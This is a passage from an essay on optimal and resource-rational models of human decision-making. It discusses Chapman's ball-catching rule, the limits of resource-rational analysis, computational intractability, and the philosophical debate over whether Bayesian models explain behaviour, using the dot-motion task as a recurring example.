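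The physicist Seville Chapman described a related rule in 1968 that works for the whole flight. Ignoring air resistance, suppose that the ball is in the air for T seconds and travels horizontally at speed u. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t). For a fielder standing at the landing point, the angle of gaze above the horizontal therefore satisfies

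tan(angle) = ½gt(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt/(2u).

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation rises at a constant rate. If the ball travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and stays up for four seconds, the tangent is 0.33 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.98 after three. For a fielder standing five metres too close to the batter, it is 0.37, 0.78 and 1.47, so it rises faster each second. If the ball is going to land in front of the fielder, the rise slows down. A fielder who runs back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down will reach the ball without knowing its horizontal speed, its flight time or the strength of gravity.

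Boris Belousov and colleagues derived the best way to catch a ball for someone with noisy vision and delayed reactions in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (2016). They found that the four main rules in the literature, including Chapman's, are optimal if the catcher has enough time to keep watching the ball, although researchers had long treated such rules as an alternative to optimality. When reactions are slow compared with the length of the flight, or when the noise changes in certain ways, the best policy is to predict where the ball will go.

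So a fielder can use a simple rule and still behave optimally. The optimal-control analysis explains why the rule works and predicts when people should abandon it. It does not show that fielders calculate the optimal policy, and a fielder who has learned Chapman's rule would not need to.

### Choosing limits to fit the data

Simon complained that Anderson's predictions came from auxiliary assumptions. Resource-rational analysis lets the modeller make even more of these assumptions, because any departure from the ideal might be optimal under some limit. In the glimpse task with two points for a correct "right", ignoring the dots is optimal if the penalty for looking is more than 0.15 points, and following them is optimal if it is less. A researcher who can choose the penalty after seeing the answers can describe either behaviour as optimal.

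The model would still fail to explain someone who always answers "left". This loses 0.2 points per trial, and no penalty for looking makes it optimal, since always answering "right" requires just as little looking. But a model with several adjustable limits would leave fewer kinds of behaviour unexplained. A modeller can also choose whether to count random errors in people's calculations as a limit within the optimal policy or as a failure to carry it out.

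In the fifth step of their method, Lieder and Griffiths encourage researchers to revise the assumed limits when predictions fail, but they warn that careless revision could make irrational behaviour look optimal. They recommend measuring the limits separately. Where this is impossible, they think a model should be judged by how well it predicts phenomena it was not designed to explain.

Dimov, Anderson and Betts (2024), in *Tight resource-rational analysis*, followed the first recommendation with a video game called Space Track. They measured the abilities that matter most for the game in separate small tasks and used the results to build mathematical models of the mental processes. They then checked these models in other small tasks, and took the time each process needs from ACT-R, the successor to Anderson's earlier cognitive architecture. Finally, they predicted how well each person would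 play if they made the best possible use of those abilities. The predictions were close to the levels people reached after practice.

This extends the strategy Ernst and Banks used for sight and touch to a much more complicated task. It meets the objection for this game, because the researchers did not choose the limits to fit how people played. The measurements depend partly on ACT-R, so an error in that theory could affect the predictions. The predictions also concern practised players, so they don't explain how anyone learns to play.

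Such measurements are difficult. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, points out that even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind. A task meant to measure memory also depends on attention, perception and how people choose to do it. The results can be uncertain. In the study of two simultaneous responses, the machine with a bottleneck fitted better, but Lieder and Griffiths cite later analyses which suggest that the mind runs several processes at once that compete for shared resources.

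Researchers can also try to infer a limit from behaviour in the main task. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated agents that saw an object, walked along a corridor and had to turn towards the matching goal. The agents' memories decayed on the way, and they acted optimally on whatever they still seemed to remember. A statistical method recovered the rate of decay from fewer than 100 steps. But the method was given the correct model of the maze and the correct kind of memory limit, so only the rate was unknown. With real people, a researcher who assumed the wrong kind of limit might get an equally precise estimate of a limit they do not have.

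### Who finds the best procedure?

In the glimpse task, working out which simple rule to use takes more calculation than applying Bayes's rule once. A person would have to compute each rule's average payoff over every direction and glimpse, and a realistic task would have far more rules to compare. Limiting the time spent comparing them would also be sensible, but choosing that limit is another problem of the same kind. If people had to solve all these problems themselves, accounting for the effort of thinking would make their task harder.

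Lewis and colleagues reply that the computation needed to find a program is separate from the computation needed to run it. The researcher does the optimisation, and they claim only that people run the resulting program. Lieder and Griffiths add that people have already acquired good procedures for most of the decisions they face, through evolution, childhood development and learning, so they can usually apply a simple rule without discovering it on the spot.

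A person could do this by learning, without calculating averages in advance. They could try each rule for a while and keep the one that earned more, but this may take a long time. In the glimpse task with two points for a correct "right" and no cost of looking, someone who tried each rule for 100 trials would pick the better one just under 80% of the time. With 1,000 trials of each, they would almost always pick it. These figures are for only two rules, in a task that never changes and gives feedback on every trial.

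This reply therefore limits where the theory should apply. The people who gave two responses at once had thousands of trials and explicit feedback, and fielders catch many balls. Someone making an unusual decision for the first time has no such experience. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and say that evolution can make up for the missing experience only if selection pressure on the ability was strong and lasted long enough. They also propose a weaker standard, under which a procedure need only be the best given what the person and their ancestors have been able to learn about the environment. This is more realistic, but the modeller must also make an assumption about what was learned.

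If many procedures earn nearly the same, as many bounds do in the dot task, even plenty of experience may not lead to the best one. Callaway and colleagues found in their calculations that a wide range of policies earned almost the same but produced different patterns of looking at the snacks, so they based their predictions on 80 near-optimal policies instead of one.

### Problems that stay hard

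Some problems may be too hard for any brain, and for learning and evolution as well. Suppose a person wants to find the most probable combination of answers to 50 related yes-or-no questions. There are about 10^15 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 questions, it would need about 40 trillion years. Some problems of this kind have structure that allows a shortcut. But for many, if a widely held assumption in computer science is true, every method that works in all cases becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Computer scientists call such problems intractable.

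The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has long argued that many theories require people to solve intractable problems, and Lieder and Griffiths cite this as a reason to include limits. Van Rooij and colleagues have also argued that approximating the ideal solution often does not make the problem tractable. For many problems in Bayesian inference, finding an answer that is guaranteed to be close to the best one is also intractable. A researcher who claims that people approximate the optimum therefore has to show that a feasible approximation exists for the problems in question.

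In the snack model, the optimal policy quickly becomes harder to find as the number of snacks grows. A standard method is to divide each estimate and each precision into a number of levels and work out the best action for every combination. With 20 levels, two snacks give 160,000 combinations, three give 64 million and ten give about 10^26. Callaway and colleagues found this method impractical for three snacks, so they used approximate policies that combined three measures of how much a person could gain from more information. They could not check how close these policies came to the optimum in the actual task, but in a simplified version that they could solve exactly, the approximation earned at least 92% of the best possible reward.

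This success is compatible with van Rooij's argument. A problem can be intractable in general and still have many cases that are easy to approximate, and choosing among three snacks may be one of them. The same method might not work for choosing from a large supermarket shelf.

Appealing to evolution or learning does not remove the difficulty either. Evolution has had an enormous number of organisms and generations, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Van Rooij and colleagues have argued that finding a good set of simple rules for an environment can itself be intractable. But evolution and learning can improve programs gradually, which lets them reach a good one without searching through all the others if a small change to a program usually makes only a small difference to how well it works. Catching a ball may be like this, because someone who nearly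 follows Chapman's rule will nearly reach the ball.

A process of this kind need not end at the best program, and a researcher who assumes only that people have a good one can no longer derive a unique prediction. Van Rooij and colleagues instead suggest finding restrictions that make the problem tractable and including them in the theory. For example, the most probable set of answers may be easy to find if each question is directly related to only a few others in a simple pattern. If people rely on such a restriction, their reasoning should get much worse when an experimenter adds connections that break the pattern, even if the number of questions stays the same.

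## Deciding what kind of explanation the model gives

Suppose the drift-diffusion model fits people's behaviour in the dot task better than its rivals do, and the bound moves roughly as it should when the payoffs change. Psychologists and philosophers would still disagree about what the model explains, partly because researchers use it in two ways. They use it as an optimal policy, which specifies how much evidence a person should require given the payoffs and the waits between trials, and as a description of a process inside the person that adds up evidence until there is enough.

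### Explaining the mind from outside

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) criticised research that tries to explain behaviour from rational principles without an account of psychological or neural processes. They called this approach Bayesian Fundamentalism and compared it to behaviourism, which restricted psychology to observable stimuli and responses.

They complained that modellers ignored much of what psychologists know about mental processes and seldom measured the environments they assumed. Bayes's rule is so simple that most of a model's content has to come from other assumptions, such as the list of hypotheses the person considers. Modellers often left it unclear whether these assumptions were claims about the mind. Many Bayesian models also restated existing theories of mental processes in new terms.

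The complaint about environments does not apply to the dot task, because the experimenters programmed the dots. The complaint about hypotheses is harder to answer. When difficulty varies, the best bound falls only for an observer who considers different strengths of motion, so a modeller who derives the falling bound has to say whether people consider them. If people know nothing about the different strengths, the model shows what would be best but not why they would lower the bound.

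Jones and Love's complaint about repetition is also partly right. Psychologists had used the diffusion model for about fifty years before Tajima and colleagues derived it as the optimal policy for choosing between two menus. Their derivation showed why such a process would be useful.

In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, six prominent Bayesian researchers (Chater, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) replied that nobody holds the view under attack. They wrote that Bayesian cognitive science is deeply concerned with algorithms, representations and neural circuits, pays attention to the structure of the environment, and compares models rigorously.

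Some earlier statements sound like the view that Jones and Love attacked. Anderson wrote in 1990 that a rational theory "focuses us on what is outside the head rather than what is inside", but a year later he wrote that rational analysis helps to define the issues for a theory of mechanisms. Zednik and Jäkel, in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, find that modellers rarely deny that mechanisms matter and that most make no commitment about them.

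Zednik and Jäkel still see some truth in the criticism. Researchers have developed explanations at all three of Marr's levels for visual perception, perceptual decisions and category learning, but for few other abilities. The dot task is therefore one of the best examples supporting Chater and colleagues' reply, but it is also unusual.

### Why birds can fly

*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) extended the criticism, arguing that Bayesian models are too flexible to be proved wrong and objecting to starting from what a mind ought to do. Many constraints on the mind come from its biology, evolutionary history and way of processing information, and are unrelated to the task. Evolution tends to produce systems that are good enough, or better than their competitors, rather than optimal. Since any reasonably good process will behave somewhat like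 the optimal one, the same data often fit both.

They distinguished "theoretical" Bayesians, who believe that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian calculations, from "methodological" Bayesians, who use the optimum only as a tool for constraining theories. They defined a Bayesian algorithm as one that stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods from incoming data, and multiplies the two for at least some alternative hypotheses.

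A running total does not clearly meet this definition. Suppose the dots go right on 60% of trials and each glimpse is correct 75% of the time. A person could start the total 0.41 units towards "right" and move it 1.10 units in the direction of each glimpse. They would give exactly the answers that Bayes's rule prescribes without multiplying anything or storing a distribution. Some researchers might still call the starting point a prior and point out that adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. Others could disagree with them about whether to call the algorithm Bayesian while agreeing on every fact about how the person decides.

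Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered that Bayesian modellers rarely aim to show that people are optimal. Modellers derive the optimal solution to a problem because, if people's behaviour matches it, that may explain why they behave as they do. Griffiths and colleagues did not think people could compute the optimum in most realistic tasks. For example, people have about 1,000 olfactory receptors and can recognise between 1,000 and 10,000 odours, so exact inference from an arbitrary pattern of receptor activity would be intractable.

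They developed Marr's comparison with flight to show how such an explanation works. A physicist might model bird flight with aerodynamics, while a biologist models the muscles and bones of the wing. Both models predict how birds fly, but the physicist's explains function and the biologist's explains mechanism, so each competes with other accounts of its own kind. A better fit for one would therefore be no reason to reject the other. The biologist's model should even fit better if it is correct, because aerodynamics alone cannot capture the deviations that muscles and bones cause.

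By this reasoning, a diffusion model with a fitted bound can predict choices in the dot task better than the optimal policy does without showing that the policy is wrong about function. But some deviations are too large or too regular to treat as details of the mechanism. Every group that Taylor and colleagues tested was more cautious than the policy that maximises reward rate, and a functional account built on reward rate does not explain that caution. The modeller has to propose another goal, such as accuracy for its own sake, or accept that the caution needs a different explanation.

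Griffiths and colleagues also imagined a future where scientists had identified every mental and neural process behind human behaviour. They thought it would still make sense to ask why people use these processes and not others, and whether a simple theory unites them. For example, a complete description of the two-group neural network from the dot task would include the balance between loss and inhibition, and the functional account would explain why that balance matters.

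Knowing the function can also explain why different mechanisms behave alike. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of the perceptual magnet effect, in which familiar speech categories distort how people hear sounds. Several earlier models had reproduced the effect, and a Bayesian analysis showed that they all approximated the same optimal solution.

### What the published papers claimed

In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) replied that if the modellers meant only this, many readers had misunderstood them. Ernst and Banks had used "statistically optimal" in their paper's title, and a well-known paper on perceived motion was titled "Motion illusions as optimal percepts".

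Bowers and Davis also discussed a model of reading by Dennis Norris, who co-wrote the reply. Norris had changed how the model decides whether a string of letters is a word, and was willing to add other influences to its prior if the data required them, but he kept the claim that readers are close to optimal. Bowers and Davis took this to suggest that the main claim was optimality itself, not a particular account of the problem readers solve.

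Some papers went further. In 2006 Wei Ji Ma, Alexandre Pouget and colleagues wrote that near-optimal behaviour implies that neurons represent probability distributions and combine them almost as Bayes's rule prescribes. Zednik and Jäkel call this inference untenable, because many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Pouget also co-wrote the 2012 reply. The rejoinder is therefore convincing about what some Bayesian researchers had claimed, whether or not most of them believed it.

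Bowers and Davis also doubted that purely functional accounts add much. Psychologists already build models of processes that work reasonably well, and these models can help explain why people perform as they do. Bowers and Davis accepted that a Bayesian model would make an important contribution if it identified a counterintuitive solution or made a new prediction that other models missed, but thought this was rare.

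The optimal policy for the dot task does have counterintuitive consequences. It is obvious without mathematics that people should be more careful when errors lose more points, but less obvious that they should spend less time on nearly hopeless trials than on moderately difficult ones. People in Starns and Ratcliff's studies spent more time on harder trials when they should have spent less. The analysis revealed a surprising fact about the task and a mistake that people make, but it did not explain why they make it.

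The two sides came closest in their discussion of probability matching. When one answer is correct on 80% of trials, people often give it about 80% of the time, although always giving it would earn more. Bowers and Davis explained this with a neural network that repeats a choice until that choice fails, then switches. Griffiths and colleagues preferred an account in which people draw a single sample from their posterior beliefs and act on it.

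When someone is 80% confident in an answer, acting on one sample from that belief gives 68% accuracy, while drawing three and following the majority gives 74%. One sample is therefore sensible if the extra six percentage points aren't worth the effort of drawing two more. Griffiths and colleagues pointed out that a process much like the one in Bowers and Davis's network can generate such samples. The two accounts might then describe the same process, with one explaining how it works and the other why it is reasonable. The account of why it is reasonable also predicts that people will draw more samples when a correct answer is worth more. Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026) return to the connection between process and function in *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*.

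### Matching the model to a mechanism

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter requirement, that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its elements map onto elements of the mechanism that produces it. By this standard, a tide table predicts high water accurately but does not explain it, because nothing in the table corresponds to the moon's gravity.

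The diffusion model partly meets this requirement when it is used to describe a process, because researchers have found rough counterparts of the running total and the bound in monkeys' brains. When it is used as an optimal policy, it also contains a reward rate and a cost of time, which have no known counterparts. So Kaplan and Craver could accept that a monkey answered because its total reached a bound, but not yet that it answered because it calculated that waiting was no longer worthwhile.

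Poyhonen observes that Kaplan and Craver's argument ultimately relies on norms that neuroscientists share, and that cognitive modellers may have other norms. This is a fair defence of a model that makes no claim about how people decide, but a modeller who does make such a claim needs something like the mapping, whatever the field's norms.

Colombo and Seriès (2012), in *Bayes in the Brain*, looked at how researchers use Bayesian models of perception. They distinguished process-oriented models, which describe the internal steps behind a performance, from performance-oriented models, which only compare the performance with a benchmark. They put Ernst and Banks's model of sight and touch in the second group. They concluded that Bayesian models of perception are, so far, tools for predicting and organising data, a view philosophers call instrumentalism.

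Their other reason was that researchers often choose priors and loss functions for mathematical convenience. Ernst and Banks assumed that all heights were equally likely beforehand, and many researchers assume that the penalty for an error grows with its square because this makes the best estimate easy to calculate. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert measured the penalty in a movement task and found that it grew roughly with the square of small errors but considerably more slowly for large ones. Colombo and Seriès argue that, to show that a model describes real features of the perceptual system, researchers should not only make such measurements but also use the measured values, unchanged, to predict behaviour in new circumstances. This may be difficult because people may have different priors and penalties in different tasks.

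Maloney and Mamassian's table of learned responses would produce near-optimal behaviour without any Bayesian calculation. It therefore provides at least one alternative explanation of the models' success, which a defender might argue would be a miracle if nothing in the brain corresponded to them.

Colombo and Seriès accepted that Bayesian models could become more than tools if they reliably predicted both behaviour and features of the underlying neural mechanisms. Research on the dot task has begun to meet this standard for the diffusion process, since the model correctly predicted the effects of silencing part of the superior colliculus. Instrumentalism now seems too cautious about the running total of evidence, but it remains reasonable for the rising cost of time that Drugowitsch and colleagues inferred from the shape of monkeys' decision bounds.

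### Are the beliefs real?

The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends the opposite attitude, realism. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2025), he explains that Bayesian decision theory began as an account of how people should reason, and that cognitive scientists increasingly use it to describe how the mind actually works. A realist takes the success of such a model as a reason to believe that people have internal states that act as priors and posteriors, and that these states change roughly as Bayes's rule prescribes. The states may be unconscious, and a realist can believe in them before anyone knows which neurons produce them.

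In the dot task, realism implies that a person has a degree of belief in "left" as well as a running total. Researchers can tell these apart only when difficulty varies, because the same total then justifies less confidence late in a trial than early. Given the same total, a person who tracks belief should bet less on a late answer than on an early one, while a person who has only the total should bet the same on both.

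Such a result would support realism but not prove it, because people could have learned that their slow answers are often wrong. Transfer between tasks is better evidence. If a prior is a real state that several abilities use, changing it in one task should affect another. Colombo and Seriès mention a 2004 study by Wendy Adams and colleagues as one of the few to use Bayesian models in this way. People normally assume that light comes from above when they judge an object's shape from its shading. Adams and colleagues changed this assumption by letting people touch the objects, and the change carried over to a different visual task.

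In a dot-motion task, a researcher could teach people that rightward motion is more common, then test whether they also expect it in a new display with a different kind of evidence. The partial transfer in the octopus and coin tasks suggests that their expectations might carry over, though perhaps incompletely.

### Guides to finding mechanisms

Zednik and Jäkel think this debate overlooks an important use of optimal models, which is to help researchers look for mechanisms. A researcher starts with an ideal observer and adjusts it until it fits behaviour, for example by adding sensory noise, assuming that people are adapted to a different environment, replacing the true probabilities and payoffs with subjective ones, or allowing some errors. The researcher then looks for an algorithm that could produce this behaviour, and for neurons that could carry out the algorithm.

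There are too many possible algorithms to test, so researchers use rules of thumb to choose among them. One, which Zednik and Jäkel call the push-down heuristic, is to take the procedure used to calculate the optimum and propose that the mind uses it too. Another is to borrow a method from statistics or artificial intelligence.

These rules suggest hypotheses but provide no evidence for them, as Zednik and Jäkel show with a simple task. People judge which of two equally common categories a bar belongs to. Bar lengths average 10 centimetres in one category and 12 in the other, with the same spread. A researcher can describe the optimal policy as working out the probability of each category and choosing the likelier one, or as checking whether the bar is shorter than 11 centimetres, and both procedures give the same answers. Pushing down the first description suggests that the brain represents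 probabilities, while the second suggests that it compares lengths with a cutoff.

The history of the diffusion model fits this account well. Wald's test was a statistical method before psychologists turned its continuous version into a theory of decisions. The optimal policy has also been an imperfect guide. It correctly suggested that less evidence would be enough later in a trial, but not that the brain would do this with a growing urgency signal instead of a falling threshold.

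Zednik and Jäkel also argue that evidence about mechanisms can help choose between optimal models that fit behaviour equally well. O'Connell and colleagues took a similar approach to fixed and falling bounds, asking what in the brain could make evidence quality vary between trials. This approach partly answers the charge that optimal models are just-so stories, but only where researchers can test the proposed mechanisms.

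An optimal model can be useful in research even if it is false, as long as it leads researchers to something true. Its usefulness is therefore only weak evidence that people decide as the model describes.

### Facts about the task

Poyhonen draws a different conclusion from the absence of mechanisms. He adopts a theory on which an explanation shows how things would have been different if something else had been different. A model of behaviour might then answer any of three questions:

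- How would the behaviour change if part of the mechanism changed?
- How would the behaviour change if the environment changed?
- How would the best possible behaviour change if the environment changed?

A rational analysis contains no mechanism, so it cannot answer the question about mechanisms. To answer the question about actual behaviour, researchers need data from a range of environments, which they rarely collect. Poyhonen concludes that most rational models answer only the question about the best possible behaviour. They describe what he calls environmental affordances, the opportunities an environment offers an agent. Such descriptions can help researchers design artificial systems or judge human performance against a standard, but they do not directly explain anyone's behaviour.

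For instance, a shorter wait between trials lowers the best bound because of how the task is set up, and this would be true if nobody had ever attempted it. Research on the dot task has gone further than Poyhonen's typical case, because experimenters have varied the delays, penalties and deadlines and measured what people did. Poyhonen notes that, with enough such data, researchers no longer need a general assumption that people are optimal. They can predict behaviour from the measured relationship, and use the optimum to ask why the relationship has that form.

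Other philosophers think that facts about an optimum can explain behaviour without describing its causes. Collin Rice argued in 2015 that optimality models in biology explain by showing how the best solution depends on constraints and trade-offs. Mazviita Chirimuuta has defended a similar view of neuroscience, in which some explanations show that a pattern of neural responses encodes information efficiently.

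Mathematics can explain some things without a causal story. A parent cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. Similarly, when all trials in the dot task are equally hard, Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem explains why no participant can be faster on average than the sequential test without making more errors from the same evidence, whatever mechanism the participant uses to decide.

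The theorem does not explain why a participant comes close to that limit. The parent in the arithmetic case has no alternative, but a person in the dot task can easily choose a bad bound. To explain why they did not, we need to know something about the person as well as the task. Rice and Chirimuuta's view therefore works best for explaining the limits on performance, and must be combined with other evidence to explain performance near them.

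### The behavioural gambit

Biologists face the same difficulty when they use optimality models to explain animal behaviour. They usually work out the optimal behaviour for an animal and assume that its evolved rules for learning and deciding will produce that behaviour. In 2013 Tim Fawcett and colleagues called this assumption the behavioural gambit.

The assumption can fail because evolution selects rules that an animal uses in many situations, and a rule that works well overall may work badly in one of them. Suppose an animal usually spends two seconds per decision on everything except deciding. If its evidence is as good as in the worked example, its best bound is 0.65. If it keeps that bound in a laboratory task where that time is only half a second, it will earn about 19% less than with the best bound for that task, 0.22.

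Analysing the laboratory task would make this animal look irrational, while analysing its usual environment would explain its behaviour. But researchers have to establish what that environment is like, because choosing a two-second wait to make the observed bound optimal would only produce another just-so story.

Poyhonen also points out that optimality claims in biology and economics typically concern aggregate behaviour, while psychologists apply them to individuals. The distinction mattered in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, where the group came close to the optimum but most individuals did not.

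### Showing that behaviour exists because it is good

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "explain". Kaplan and Craver want to know how a decision happens, and Griffiths and colleagues want to know why people decide in that way. Both could be right about the dot task. Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word the same way. Realists and instrumentalists disagree about whether people have internal states that act as degrees of belief. Bowers and Davis disagree with their opponents about whether deriving an optimum is a productive way to start. These are questions to answer with experiments and the record of successful research.

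It is also a factual question whether people behave as they do because that behaviour is good for them. Griffiths and colleagues said only that a match with the optimum "may" be the reason people behave as they do. They claimed that a functional account can show why natural selection might favour one mechanism over another, not that evolution aimed at Bayesian calculation. Zednik and Jäkel cite the philosopher David Danks, who pointed out that people might act optimally by historical accident, or because they have no other option. A why-explanation is true only if the benefits of the behaviour helped bring it about, through evolution or learning, or because the person worked them out.

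For example, someone might be unable to concentrate on the dots for more than about a second, in a task where it is best to stop after about a second. This person would earn as much as someone who had learned the bound from rewards, and a model of the optimal policy would fit both equally well.

The history of the behaviour can help distinguish these cases. Hanks and colleagues' monkeys changed their decision speed gradually as the task changed, which suggests that the consequences of earlier decisions shaped their stopping rule. This does not show that they used the rule because it was optimal, since they could have settled on any rule that earned more reward than the others they had tried.

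Rewards may also explain only part of a rule. Many bounds earn nearly the same reward, so rewards could explain why someone's bound stays within a broad range but would explain little about its exact position. The differences between the bounds of the four people Kira and colleagues tested probably need another explanation.

A more direct test would remove the supposed benefit, such as reaching the next trial sooner by stopping early. Researchers could train a second group on trials that all last the same total time, however quickly the person answers. If people stop early to save time, this group should learn to watch for longer. If it develops the same bound as the first group, saving time is probably not the reason for the bound.

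The monkeys in Drugowitsch and colleagues' study had already faced a limited version of this condition, and they often answered early even though a quick correct answer saved no time. The effort of watching and incomplete learning could both explain this, but the two explanations predict different results if researchers make watching easier or signal clearly when the reward will become available.
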